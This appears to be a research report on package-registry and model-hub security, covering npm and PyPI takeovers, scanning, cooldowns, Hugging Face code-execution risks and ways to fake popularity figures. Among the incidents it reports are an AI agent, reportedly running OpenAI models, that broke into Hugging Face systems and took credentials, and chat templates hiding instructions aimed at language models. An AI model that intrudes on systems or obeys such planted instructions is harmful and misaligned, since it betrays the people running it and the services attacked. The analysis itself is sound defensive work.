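No study seems to have tested whether any of these rules reduced takeovers on a package registry. The closest figure comes from ordinary email accounts. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) cites a reported 50% fall in account theft after Google turned on two-step login for 150 million accounts in 2021.

The effect on registries could well be smaller than on Google accounts. Thieves who will take any Google account can try millions of leaked passwords and move on when a second factor stops them, but an attacker who wants one particular popular package has a reason to keep trying other methods.

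Older registry figures aren't a usable baseline. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) counted more than 300 malicious packages by August 2019, but its yearly totals combine hijacked packages with typosquats and other fakes.

*The Acceleration*, by the security company Phoenix Security, lists 59 attack campaigns from June 2024 to June 2026, with separate figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The first row below is the total minus those two figures.

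| Period | Campaigns | Campaigns per month |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 14 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 37 | 6.2 |

Listed attacks became about five times as frequent just after npm limited its keys, but the limits almost certainly didn't cause this. The list also covers other kinds of attack, and attacks on code editors and AI tools, and security companies may have been looking harder. One active group can also change the totals a lot. OpenSourceMalware attributes to TeamPCP 64% of the malicious packages with more than 10,000 weekly downloads in the recent surge it recorded.

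Still, hijacks probably did increase. In Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments*, a researcher recalls that compromises of popular packages were "close to unheard of" in 2023, but new ones appeared every week in 2026. If the login and publishing rules reduced hijacks, other causes increased them by more.

Comparing registries doesn't settle whether login rules reduce hijacks either. PyPI requires two-factor login from everyone who publishes, while npm's 2022 rule covered only popular packages, so if requiring it strongly reduced hijacks, PyPI should have relatively few. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* attributes 156 of 311 incidents between January and July 2026 to npm and about 22 (7.1%) to PyPI, a ratio of seven to one. But OpenSourceMalware's database has 13 times as many malicious packages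 from npm as from PyPI, so PyPI has no fewer incidents than its share of malware would suggest. The comparison is also weak because both lists include fake packages and neither divides takeovers by the number of publishers.

The 2022 thresholds offer a better test. Packages with 900,000 weekly downloads are much like those with 1.1 million, but npm's rule covered the smaller ones only if they had many dependents. If requiring two-factor login prevents takeovers, they should have been rarer just above the download threshold. npm could check this in its own records, but there may be too few takeovers near the threshold to measure a difference, since Databricks found only a few hijacked packages a month outside the big waves.

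Databricks also tracked what malware tried to steal. The share of packages that targeted npm keys peaked at 22% in March 2026 and fell below 5% from May. The fall may mean that npm's limits had made keys less useful, or that other kinds of malware had become more common. The study began in December 2025, the month npm revoked its classic keys, so it has no earlier figures for comparison, and the peak came three months after the revocation.

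### Did attackers move from passwords to keys and phishing?

A common explanation is that two-factor login pushed attackers from using passwords to phishing and using stolen keys. The largest takeovers of 2026 support part of this explanation.

| Date in 2026 | Hijacked packages | Reported way in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 27 March | LiteLLM and Telnyx (PyPI) | Stolen publishing keys |
| 11 May | 42 TanStack packages (npm) | The project's own release workflow |
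| 19 May | 323 packages (npm) | One maintainer's account or key |
| 1 June | At least 32 Red Hat packages (npm) | An employee's GitHub account |
| 4 August | keyv and related packages (npm) | The maintainer's GitHub account |
| November | Ethersphere's bee-js (npm) | The project's release workflows |

None of these reportedly began with a reused registry password or a fake registry login page. Attackers used stolen keys in the PyPI cases and perhaps in the one on 19 May. In the other four, they went through GitHub, where the projects keep and build their code. It is more accurate to say that attackers moved from registry logins to keys and then to build systems. Passwords and phishing may still matter earlier in an attack, because either could give an attacker access to someone's GitHub account.

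This list consists of well-known cases, not a random sample. It leaves out the axios case because OpenSourceMalware calls it a takeover without saying how the attacker got in.

The attack on TanStack, which makes popular tools for building websites, is the clearest example of the new method. Vulners' *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in about six minutes, using the project's genuine trusted publisher. Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* describes how they were able to do this.

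1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any outsider can. An automated workflow ran their code with more access than it should have had.
2. Their code altered files in a cache, a store of files that different workflows reuse.
3. The release workflow loaded the altered files.
4. When that workflow received its short-lived publishing key, the attackers' code took the key and used it.

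A key that expires after 15 minutes doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the build system when the key arrives. The malicious versions carried valid build records, because TanStack's own workflow had produced the credentials. Patch Day Alert believes this was the first documented npm malware with valid build records.

Another incident followed in June, when attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish packages that together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42. Databricks reports that a wave of attacks that month used trusted publishing to republish every package in one company's namespace in a single day. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions published in August, all with valid records. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER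 Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September.

The 19 May attack was larger but less sophisticated. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports 639 malicious versions of packages with about 16 million combined weekly downloads. All of them may have been published from a single maintainer's account, which is a good reason to limit how many packages one key can control.

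The August wave began with keyv, a data storage package, and eight related packages. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* traces these compromises to the maintainer's GitHub account. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, puts the full wave at more than 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts it at more than 1,300. The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal traffic, so they are a poor measure of the number of victims. According to Databricks, attackers republished the most popular affected packages through compromised build systems.

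Attackers were still targeting release workflows in November, when they used Ethersphere's to distribute malware that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

Trusted publishing is still better than stored keys. It would probably have prevented the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks in the form they took, and both projects adopted it afterwards, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). But it moves the risk to the workflow. PyPI warns that weaknesses there "can be equivalent to credential compromise", and tells owners to guard a trusted publisher as carefully as a key.

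### The newest rules

GitHub describes two June 2026 changes to workflows that would have made the TanStack attack much harder. A standard tool for fetching code now blocks untrusted code by default in the riskiest situations, and workflows that outsiders can trigger no longer have write access to the shared cache.

npm's most promising change is staged publishing, which began in May 2026. A build system can prepare a release, but nobody can install it until an owner approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) had promised this as a way for maintainers to catch unintended changes. An attacker who controls only the build system can't complete that step. An owner could still approve a malicious release without reading it, especially if the project publishes several times a day, and the feature is optional.

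Since June 2026, npm has also made influential accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to notice a takeover, but it doesn't affect an attacker who steals a working key and changes nothing on the account.

In July 2026, PyPI also began refusing new files once a release is 14 days old. Until then, someone with a stolen key could add a malicious file to a years-old release, so even a user who requested that exact version might have received it. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method.

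Before introducing the rule, PyPI measured how many projects it would disrupt, which registries rarely do. Some projects add files to an old release to support a new version of Python. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56, or 0.4%, had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. Those projects can publish a new version instead, so the rule seems well worth the disruption.

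### What Hugging Face requires of publishers

Hugging Face offers most of the same protections but makes fewer of them compulsory. It doesn't appear to require two-factor login from everyone who publishes a model. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, organisations on a paid plan can require it of their members. Individual users can add an authenticator app or a passkey. Passkeys can also replace the password, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*.

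Hugging Face explains that a "write" publishing key can change any repository its owner can change, while a fine-grained key can be limited to particular models. Organisations accept both kinds by default, and paid plans let administrators require fine-grained ones, according to Hugging Face's token policy documentation. In July 2026, the hub added ready-made sets of permissions for common tasks (Hugging Face, *Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026), which should make fine-grained keys easier to set up.

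Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing on 8 June 2026, more than three years after PyPI. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (Hugging Face, 2026) compares it with the npm and PyPI versions. Its keys last an hour, compared with 15 minutes on PyPI, and are limited to one repository, according to NewReleases' *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0*. Hugging Face has not published adoption figures. Adoption may be slower than for software because many people upload a model from the machine that trained it, without a build workflow.

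Publishers can also choose whether to sign changes to a repository with GPG, an older system closely related to the PGP signatures that PyPI dropped in favour of build records. The usual loading library doesn't check these signatures, so someone who loads a model by name would not notice if one were missing. Even a valid signature would show only who published the weights, not whether the training was harmful or facts had been edited.

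### What leaked hub keys have allowed

People often leave Hugging Face keys in code. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* reports 114 occurrences per million commits. Some of these keys no longer work and others can only read files, so this figure doesn't measure how often people expose models to tampering.

In late 2023, researchers at Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face keys in public code. Some gave write access to models belonging to well-known organisations, including Meta. An attacker with such a key could have silently replaced a popular model for everyone who hadn't pinned a specific version. The researchers reported the keys instead of using them, and nobody seems to have documented a real attack of this kind on a major model.

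Hugging Face's Python client also put keys at risk on users' machines by storing them in files that other users of the same computer could often read, according to Aikido. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0, and version 1.16.0 fixed it. It matters mainly on shared machines, which are common in university labs.

Hugging Face has itself reported two security incidents involving secrets. In 2024, it suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces, so it revoked some keys and recommended fine-grained ones, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. In July 2026, an AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of its production systems and took several credentials that its services used (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies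 say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that this doesn't prove the intruder lacked the access to do so. Two-factor login for publishers would not have helped in either case, because the intruders went after the hub's own systems. A signature made with a key that the hub never holds could help, since an intruder could change a model's files but couldn't sign them as the publisher. This would protect users only if the library that loads the model checked the signature and refused files without a valid one.

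## Do malware scanning and fast removal reduce the number of victims?

Fast removal almost certainly reduces the number of victims, because a malicious package gets more installs the longer it stays available. Scanning probably helps too, but no registry or model hub seems to have published what share of malware its scanners catch. Nobody seems to have compared compromise rates before and after either measure was introduced, so the evidence is mostly arithmetic and replays of past attacks.

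### How minutes turn into victims

The number of victims is roughly three numbers multiplied together:

victims ≈ installs per minute × minutes online × share of installs that run the malicious code

The exposure window is the time between a malicious upload and its removal. The LiteLLM hijack of March 2026 is a good worked example because PyPI published most of the numbers.

1. People and build systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute.
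2. The malicious versions had about 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or 783 a minute. That is 46% of the normal rate, and the remaining installs were presumably pinned to older versions.
3. The malware ran during installation, so the third factor was close to 1.

The result, 1,700 × 0.46 × 152 × 1 ≈ 119,000, counts downloads, including repeats and mirror copies, rather than machines.

The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. If the install rate had stayed the same, different removal times would have led to these totals:

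| Time until removal | Downloads of malicious versions |
|---|---|
| 79 minutes (at the first report) | 62,000 |
| 152 minutes (what happened) | 119,000 |
| 24 hours | 1.1 million |

PyPI's quick response therefore probably prevented about a million downloads, compared with a response that took a day. But even an instant response to the first report would have left 62,000 downloads. To reduce that number much further, somebody has to find the malware before users do, or users have to wait longer before installing new releases.

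A malicious package that stays up for a long time does less damage when few people install it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud login keys and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. The malicious LiteLLM versions reached the same total in about 47 minutes.

### How long malicious packages stay online

Malware used to stay available for months. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. The median package was available for 67 days before anyone reported it publicly, and the mean was 209 days. In the longest case, an attacker took over an abandoned npm package, and the malware stayed available for 1,216 days.

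Recent response times are far shorter. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) found that, excluding seven reports that took more than two weeks, administrators dealt with most reports within about eight hours. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
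|---|---|---|
| *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, 2015 to 2019 | Upload to public report | Median 67 days |
| PyPI, 2023 | Report to response | Most within about 8 hours |
| PyPI, 2025 | Report to response | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, maximum 4 days |
| Santos-Grueiro, 2018 to 2026 | Upload to removal, for 41 hijacked releases | Median 3.1 hours, known maximum 2.5 days |

The exposure times of 67 days and three hours come from mostly different kinds of attack, so they don't show that exposure fell. Most packages in the older collection were typosquats, which few people install, so few people notice them. Santos-Grueiro studied hijacks, including some of very popular packages, where thousands of users may see something odd within an hour.

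PyPI's response times also start when somebody files a report, so a package that goes unnoticed for three years and is removed two hours after the first report counts as a two-hour response. A 2024 PyPI chart is better evidence of improvement because it covers the whole period from a project's creation to its removal. It shows a decline from months and days to hours and minutes, though it can't include malware that nobody has found.

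npm doesn't seem to publish comparable figures. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* says that thousands of packages remain on npm even though credible researchers have reported them as malicious. It doesn't list them, so the claim is hard to check, but it is a reason not to judge npm by the few hijacks that made the news.

Removing a package from the main registry doesn't always end the exposure either. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on PyPI mirrors around the world. Some mirrors keep malicious packages after PyPI has deleted them.

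### Quarantine and outside reports

Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators responded to malware mainly by deleting the whole project. Deletion is very hard to undo, so they had to be sure before acting. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible alternative. An administrator can quarantine a project, which hides it from installers and prevents its owner from changing it, then decide later whether to restore or delete it.

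By the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project had broken PyPI's rules by disguising its code, which its owner then corrected. Since the administrators made so few mistakes, they could probably have acted on weaker evidence.

PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Any logged-in user can report a project, and a group of trusted security researchers can send reports directly to PyPI's systems. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM.

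PyPI had only one full-time security employee in 2024, and a removal over the 4 July holiday weekend that year took about four days. PyPI therefore planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. One proposal required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Requiring two people makes it harder to take a legitimate project offline with a false report.

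Automatic quarantine was working by March 2026, when it stopped the hijacked Telnyx package 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM. Telnyx may have taken longer because the system was waiting for more trusted reports. Two cases can't show which method is faster on average, but automation should help most at night and on holidays.

In the 2024 design, a quarantine also hides a project's clean versions. This does no harm when the whole project is fake. But if about 900 people and build systems a minute are requesting clean versions of LiteLLM, a quarantine will make all of those installs fail. PyPI accepted this in 2024 because hijacks of established projects were rare, but they are less rare now.

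### Waiting before installing new versions

Users can also protect themselves by refusing any version less than a few days old, a practice developers call a cooldown. This gives others time to find and remove malware.

Santos-Grueiro found that a strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41 hijacked releases (88%), and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40 (98%). William Woodruff had earlier found that eight of ten attacks had exposure windows of less than a week, as reported in *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 well-known incidents and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

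These three reviews overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations. They also include only discovered attacks, mostly well-known ones that were usually found quickly. A seven-day wait would have done little against the packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, since more than half of them stayed online for over two months.

Waiting did better than a more complicated defence, an optional rule in the package manager pnpm. The rule refuses a version if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier version's, for example because a build record is missing. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and that a one-day wait would have kept out 12 of those 17 anyway.

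The rule also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A waiting period does less harm because it only delays legitimate releases, but the delay can matter if the release fixes a security flaw.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, avoids the worst of this problem. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a routine update, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). An update skips the wait only if someone has labelled it as a security fix.

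Few projects set a waiting period for updates before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 (9%) had set a waiting period at any time in the ten months after the option became available. The most common choice was seven days. Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, often because an automated checking tool had flagged the missing setting.

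Dependabot's default doesn't cover someone who types an install command, or a build server that always fetches the newest version. Those installs made up nearly half of LiteLLM's traffic, and they need a wait in the installer itself. pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, though it installs a version less than a day old if no older one meets the request. In April 2026, PyPI recommended that developers set a wait of about three days for every project on their machines, a setting the Python installer uv already supported.

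All of this evidence comes from replaying old attacks. Nobody seems to have measured whether projects that wait suffer fewer compromises. GitHub could measure this by counting how often Dependabot proposed a version that later turned out to be malicious, before and after the default changed in July 2026.

### What happens if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and discover the problem. If everyone waited, there might be no one to do that.

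Whether waiting before installing a new release helps depends on who finds the malware. Suppose only users notice it, and only after 62,000 installs, as many as the malicious LiteLLM versions had before the first report. If everyone waits three days, those installs happen three days later. But if a security company's scan finds the malware three hours after the upload, everyone is still waiting and nobody installs it.

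Real attacks fall somewhere in between. PyPI attributes the LiteLLM reports to concerned users, some of whom may have noticed the problem only because they had installed the package. It also says outside researchers regularly scan the registry, and it credits its trusted reporters with stopping the Telnyx attack. PyPI could help settle the question by publishing how often the first report comes from a scanner and how often it comes from someone who installed the package.

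The objection matters little in practice today, because many people still install new versions immediately. It would matter more if every installer waited the same number of days by default.

Attackers could also adapt by publishing malware that stays inactive until most people's waiting periods are over. GitHub acknowledges that a wait does little against dormant malware. But this tactic leaves the code public for longer, which gives scanners more time to find it. Datadog Security Labs says waiting also doesn't help with accidental security flaws, which can remain in a package for years.

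A waiting period could work for model hubs too. A one-day wait would have kept out the fake OpenAI model of May 2026, which Hugging Face removed in less than a day. The wait would have to restart whenever a file changed, because one attacker in November 2026 uploaded harmless models and made them malicious two to four days later.

### Scanning before publication on npm

A registry can scan each package before releasing it, so everyone waits and nobody has to install it first. npm announced this kind of scanning in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, and sometimes 15 or more. npm then publishes the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. Publishers of blocked packages may be able to appeal.

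The delay from scanning uploads before publication is a minor inconvenience for honest publishers. Users are never exposed to the malware the scan catches, whereas even fast removal leaves them exposed for some time.

But npm hasn't said how much malware the scan catches. OpenSourceMalware points out that npm was already scanning every version after publication and several large attacks still spread. It expects the new system to catch known malware and careless typosquats, but to miss packages that turn malicious in a later version, run only under certain conditions or download their harmful code from elsewhere. This prediction is untested but plausible, since five minutes leaves little time to run a package and watch what it does.

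OpenSourceMalware also argues that a five-minute scan contradicts npm's earlier statement that a person reviews every detection. This argument is less convincing, because npm can release harmless packages after five minutes and hold suspicious ones for longer.

The hijacks of keyv and hundreds of other npm packages began on 4 August, a week after the announcement. Either the scan wasn't fully running by then or it missed them. The announcement doesn't give a start date for the scan, so these attacks don't show how well it works.

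### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans files whenever someone uploads or changes them, and shows the results as badges next to the files. Siddiq and colleagues compared five model hubs and found that Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning as of October 2025. OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer vision models, has people review contributions instead. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub documented neither scanning nor review.

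| Scanner on Hugging Face | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV, an antivirus program | Files that match known malware |
| PickleScan | Pickle files that would run dangerous code when opened |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and keys that publishers uploaded by mistake |
| Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog | Other attacks hidden in model files |

These tools were designed for older attacks, which put harmful code in a weights file or used ordinary malware. Attackers in 2026 often put their instructions elsewhere.

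Many of the attacks used ordinary Python files. Legitimate models also come with Python files that download data and start other programs, so a scanner can't treat those actions as proof of an attack. The fake OpenAI model's script fetched its harmful command from another website, which meant that much of the evidence was never on Hugging Face.

Malicious chat templates are even harder to detect. The ones in November contained English instructions for a language model, and antivirus programs don't normally flag ordinary English text. Two of the models with these templates also had a trojan hidden in a part of the file that normal software doesn't read, so a scanner that reads only what that software reads will miss it.

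Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on about 46,000 repositories with custom code. The tools found nothing in the Python code that runs when a model loads. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the tools mainly examine weights files.

### Why a small error rate causes so many false alarms

Almost every item on a hub is harmless, so most alerts from even a very accurate scanner will be false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless repositories would raise about 3,270 false alarms on Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories. The scan of the whole hub in November 2026 found five malicious repositories, so even if the scanner caught all five, only about one alert in 655 would be correct.

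The same scanner would do much better on npm. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages there each day, and that hundreds contain malicious code. The table is based on 300 malicious packages.

| | One day's packages on npm | All public models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 30,000 | 3,270,000 |
| Malicious items | 300 | 5 |
| False alarms at 0.1% | 30 | 3,270 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 91% | 0.15% |

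The npm result depends heavily on the number of malicious packages. GitHub's public database added only about 18 malicious npm packages a day in the year to May 2026. If that were the true number, about 38% of alerts would be right instead of 91%. The Hugging Face figure probably makes scanning look worse than it is, because it leaves out everything the hub had already removed.

False alarms are a smaller problem for the hub than for its users. If an employee needs five minutes to check an alert, 3,270 alerts take about 270 hours, or seven working weeks. A company of Hugging Face's size could do that, though it would have to repeat some of the work whenever files or scanning rules changed. But if it showed users every alert unchecked, they would soon learn to ignore them.

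Automatic blocking is also risky. GitHub says a person reviewed each detection because a false-alarm rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of honest npm releases every day.

False alarms left developers without one malware defence for about four years. GitHub paused Dependabot's warnings about malware in npm dependencies in 2022 because too many were false alarms, set off by companies' private packages that had the same names as malicious public ones. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced the warnings' return in March 2026, with changes meant to reduce the noise.

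### How accurate the scanners are

Real scanners can do much worse than 0.1%. Siddiq and colleagues also searched the repositories with YARA, a tool that checks files against rules describing malware. At least one of the 7,657 rules they took from public collections matched in 2,562 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code, or 7%.

About 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a file format for 3D images. Most of the other common matches related to software for running virtual machines. The researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in these matches, so public rule collections seem nearly useless on model hubs without major adjustment.

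They also ran three tools that look for insecure programming. The tools flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but the flagged repositories weren't necessarily dangerous. Most of the alerts from one tool, Bandit, concerned a common Python statement that programmers use to check their assumptions. Such tools are useful for improving honest code but are little use for judging an author's intentions.

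Research on package scanners has found mixed results. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* used rules to find suspicious packages. Over several rounds, the researchers checked these packages and refined the rules. They reported 339 packages to the registries.

| Registry | Reported | Confirmed and removed |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| RubyGems | 291 | 252 (87%) |
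| npm | 41 | 19 (46%) |
| Total | 339 | 278 (82%) |

The 82% is a good result, and the true figure could be higher, since npm may not have reviewed some reports. But it describes a scanner and human reviewers working together, and it doesn't measure how much malware they missed. The 2023 study of PyPI tested several detection tools and concluded that many couldn't detect malicious packages effectively. Newer scanners may well do better, and the registries and hubs could check this using their records of malicious items that their scanners passed and somebody else later reported.

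### Removing ways to run code

Some defences stop a file from running code, so they don't have to recognise malware as a scanner does. They reduce the third factor in the calculation, the share of installs that run the malicious code, and they raise no false alarms. But they can break legitimate packages that need to run code.

npm took this approach with install scripts. GitHub announced in June 2026 that version 12 of the npm installer would turn them off by default, while letting users approve the ones they need. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, 56% of malicious packages ran their code at installation. Another 43% waited until a program used the package, so attackers already know how to work without install scripts. The change should still protect people who install a package and never use it, and it makes worms slower to spread.

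Safetensors does the same for model weights, so no scanner is needed to check whether opening them is safe. It protects against pickle malware better than any scanner, as long as people use it and loading tools reject the alternatives.

Siddiq and colleagues say adoption of safer formats such as safetensors is low, but they don't give a figure. Adoption would be easy to measure because file names are public on every hub. The useful figures would be the share of models that offer only pickle weights and the share of downloads that go to them.

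Safetensors would have stopped the small fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, which used a pickle file, but none of the larger attacks on Hugging Face that year, which relied on Python files, scripts and chat templates. Attackers may have changed methods because pickle files had become harder to use, but nobody has shown this.

### The trust_remote_code switch

Leaving trust_remote_code off is supposed to stop a model's Python files from running. Siddiq and colleagues compared how common these files are on the five hubs.

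| Hub | Share of repositories with custom code | Number with custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 |

On Hugging Face, then, people can leave the switch off for more than 98% of models without losing anything. But the exceptions are becoming more common. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. That month, Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3, which led many people to publish their own versions.

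The switch also works only if people understand it. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions and found that some developers thought it only let the library read information about a model, while others confused it with pinning. None of the five hubs offered a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment where the code could run without reaching the user's files.

A sandbox would be a better default than a warning for models that need custom code. It would take more work to build, and some models might run more slowly or need extra permissions, but it would limit the damage even when a user trusts the wrong person.

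### A flaw that bypassed the switch

For about six months, a model could run code even with the switch off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that Pluto Security found the flaw, CVE-2026-4372.

Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, explains that the transformers library let a model's configuration file change some internal settings that outsiders weren't meant to control. One of these settings could make the library download and run Python code from another repository on the hub. The user saw no warning, and safetensors didn't help because the attack didn't use the weights.

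The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, up to 5.2. Attackers could exploit it only on machines that also had the optional kernels package, which is common on servers with graphics cards. Pluto reported it to Hugging Face in February 2026, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March. Pluto published the details in June, which gave users three months to update.

Pluto estimates that the vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads. That figure is much higher than the number of machines at risk, partly because many machines with those versions lacked the kernels package. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Underhill reports a real attack that used the flaw.

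Updating the library fixes this vulnerability. Pluto also recommends searching stored configuration files for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, whose presence is a warning sign. More generally, Underhill recommends testing unfamiliar models in an isolated environment and keeping long-lived passwords and keys off any machine that loads such models. These precautions would have limited the damage from CVE-2026-4372 even before anyone knew about it.

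## How could a model hub make its popularity figures harder to fake?

The most useful changes would probably be counting each downloader at most once a day and having a person check unfamiliar models before they reach the top of the trending page. Either would have made the fake OpenAI model of May 2026 much harder to promote. No platform seems to have published figures for fake engagement before and after such a change, so the evidence is mostly calculations based on known cases.

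### Merging repeated requests

Hugging Face could count model downloads the way it counts dataset downloads, treating all requests from one IP address within five minutes as one download. It already changed its dataset counter in September 2024. Before then, it counted each call to the function that loads a dataset, except calls from its own automated tests.

Under that rule, faking the fake OpenAI model's count would have taken about 1,130 addresses instead of one ordinary computer. A longer merging period would require even more addresses.

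| Requests merged over | Most downloads from one address in 18 hours | Addresses needed for 244,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 216 | 1,130 |
| 1 hour | 18 | 13,556 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 244,000 |

The five-minute rule is weak against a patient attacker. One address could add 8,640 downloads in 30 days, so four addresses could produce the 28,412 downloads that Antipov reports for the most popular fake Qwen2 repository. If the hub counted each address once a day, an attacker would need 948 addresses to reach that total in the same period.

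The table overstates the protection, because honest models' counts would fall too, and a fake model only has to look popular compared with them. Counting each user once a day seems to remove roughly 95% of Hugging Face's downloads. If new models lost the same share, a successful small model's first-week count would fall from 24,000 to about 1,200. An attacker with 1,200 addresses could match that in a day.

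The hub would also have to decide what counts as one address. A home connection that uses IPv6, the newer addressing system, usually gets a block of at least 2^64 addresses, so the hub should treat the whole block as one address.

A longer period would also undercount people on shared connections more severely. The hub could reduce this error by counting signed-in users separately, even when they share an address.

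ClawHub, the registry of skills for AI agents, has tried hourly merging, and Silverfort's researchers still found another way to raise the counter. Merging may still work, but the rule has to cover every way of raising the counter.

Another simple improvement would be to count only requests that deliver a model's weights. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository contained no model, so its count would have been zero. But an attacker could get around this by uploading any weights file and downloading it repeatedly.

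### Counting accounts instead of requests

A stricter counter would show how many different signed-in accounts downloaded a model in the past 30 days. Hugging Face already has the data for this in the request logs it sells to large customers, and it could publish only the total number of accounts for each model.

With this counter, the fake OpenAI model would have needed 244,000 accounts to show 244,000 downloads. If the attacker had only the 667 accounts that liked the repository, the counter would have shown at most 667 downloads plus those by real users.

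The price of fake GitHub stars gives a rough idea of the cost. The lowest price He and colleagues found was $0.10 per star. At that price, 244,000 actions by separate accounts would cost $24,400, and 667 would cost about $67. Hugging Face accounts may cost more or less, but the attacker would have to pay for something that is currently free.

Many genuine downloads come from people and machines that haven't signed in, such as build servers, beginners following a tutorial and people who don't want the hub to know what they use. Counting accounts instead of downloads would leave them out and favour models that require users to sign in before downloading.

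Hugging Face could avoid most of this by showing both how many requests a model received and how many accounts made them. A day-old model with 244,000 requests from 900 accounts would look odd. The comparison is most useful for new models, because the same gap would mean much less for an old model that thousands of servers reload automatically.

Researchers have counted users once a day to study which models people adopt, but nobody seems to have reported whether showing such a count to the public reduces fraud.

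### Giving some likes less weight

GitHub gives every star equal weight, which He and colleagues argue makes the count easy to manipulate. They suggest giving more weight to stars from active accounts or from developers who actually use the project. They cite Stack Overflow's reputation system and Yelp's review filter as examples of systems designed to counter bad contributions, but they don't report how well either works.

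A model hub could give each like a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the account's first 90 days. If all 667 accounts that liked the fake OpenAI model had been three days old, their likes would have counted as about 22. If the attacker had created the accounts 90 days in advance, the likes would have counted in full. HiddenLayer doesn't report how old the accounts were.

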